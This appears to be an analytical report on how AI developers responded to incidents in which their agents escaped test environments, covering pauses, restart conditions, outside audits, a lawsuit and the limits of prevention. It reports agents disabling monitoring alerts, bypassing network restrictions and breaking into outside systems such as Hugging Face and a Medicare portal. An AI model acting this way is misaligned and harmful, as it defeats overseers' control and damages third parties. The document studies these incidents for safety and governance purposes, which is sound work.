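Stopping everything took longer, because OpenAI first had to find what was running. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models involved, but found and stopped one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An up-to-date inventory of running models would have been useful whatever the incident. OpenAI has since begun building tools to halt evaluations across the company, and to end them automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert.

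Responding to an incident depends on the alert going out. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

Outside investigators helped mainly after the incidents. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently assessed the agents' behaviour. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other groups access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material. Investigators with this kind of access could find problems before they affect anyone outside OpenAI, but they are less likely to find something new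 if they must agree beforehand where to look.

### Pausing and restarting

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, along with models derived from it. It would allow work to resume one workload at a time, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on the environment, network access and prompts.

In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. In a statement quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company's largest planned run would wait while smaller ones helped to test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

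Twenty-three days later, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions again, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts this as OpenAI's second training pause since July. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier activity by agents on US government websites. It reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

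Anthropic similarly halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These pauses show that developers can halt even valuable training runs at short notice. The restart conditions are less convincing, because outsiders cannot check whether a company is "confident". OpenAI's staff presumably also thought it was safe to resume on 7 July. A stricter condition would require the developer to replay the incident and show that the new controls stop it. US agencies recommended this in October, in voluntary practices summarised by The National Law Review.

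A replay tests only the old route, so the developer also needs testers who try new ones. A modest numerical threshold could help here. If 3,000 varied escape attempts all fail, then by the rule of three the success rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, at least for attempts of that kind. But if agents then make a million attempts, a rate just under that limit would still allow almost 1,000 escapes. The developer probably needs both to require a lower rate before restarting and to make sure it can deal with the escapes that remain.

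### The argument that prevention would have been cheaper

Critics can use the same incidents to argue for prevention. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of putting growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found similar problems, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified those affected. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

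OpenAI's findings support part of the criticism. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it introduced later would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the evaluation. It has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which would have blocked the agents in the Medicare case too.

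Preventing the incident by stopping one evaluation on 27 June would also have been much less disruptive than dealing with it afterwards. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on the aftermath, according to the complaint as described in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, and OpenAI lost weeks of training.

The critics are right about July. By then OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet several times and knew how to cut the connection, so the situation met both of Wildavsky's conditions for relying on anticipation. Their argument is weaker for the first escapes in May, before anyone had seen agents behave this way. Some research tasks also needed web pages or software packages from outside, so cutting every connection would have disrupted that research.

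The argument also does not favour numerical thresholds over backstops. Cutting a test network off from the internet is itself a hazard-agnostic measure, and a probability limit would have led OpenAI to take it only if the risk estimate had included agents escaping from tests.

Even a hundredfold improvement in prevention does not stop every attack, so a response team still has work to do. The September incident followed weeks of work on safeguards, which suggests that incidents do occur in practice despite prevention.

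### How far these cases can be generalised

The known cases are a small and unusual sample. OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents in October, while California alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals use different definitions, so they can't be used to calculate what share of incidents is public. Most of the detailed cases involve OpenAI, which may be partly because it has published more than its competitors.

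Most of the evidence is also self-reported. The Australian documents and Hugging Face's disclosure provide some independent checks on dates, but outsiders can't easily check what a developer knew or when. OpenAI's claim that newer monitoring would have caught the July attack is especially hard to assess, because the company made that claim after learning what to look for.

The harm was limited and mostly recoverable, and the agents were trying to get answers to their test questions, not to cause damage. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how well a response would work after a pathogen release or the theft of a model's weights.

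Some severe incidents would be noticed sooner than most of these were. An attack that shut down a hospital, for example, would be obvious at once. Responders were involved within a day of the 4 July outage, while the access to the Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. The theft of a model's weights could be irreversible, and it could be as hard to notice as the portal access because the original model would keep running normally.
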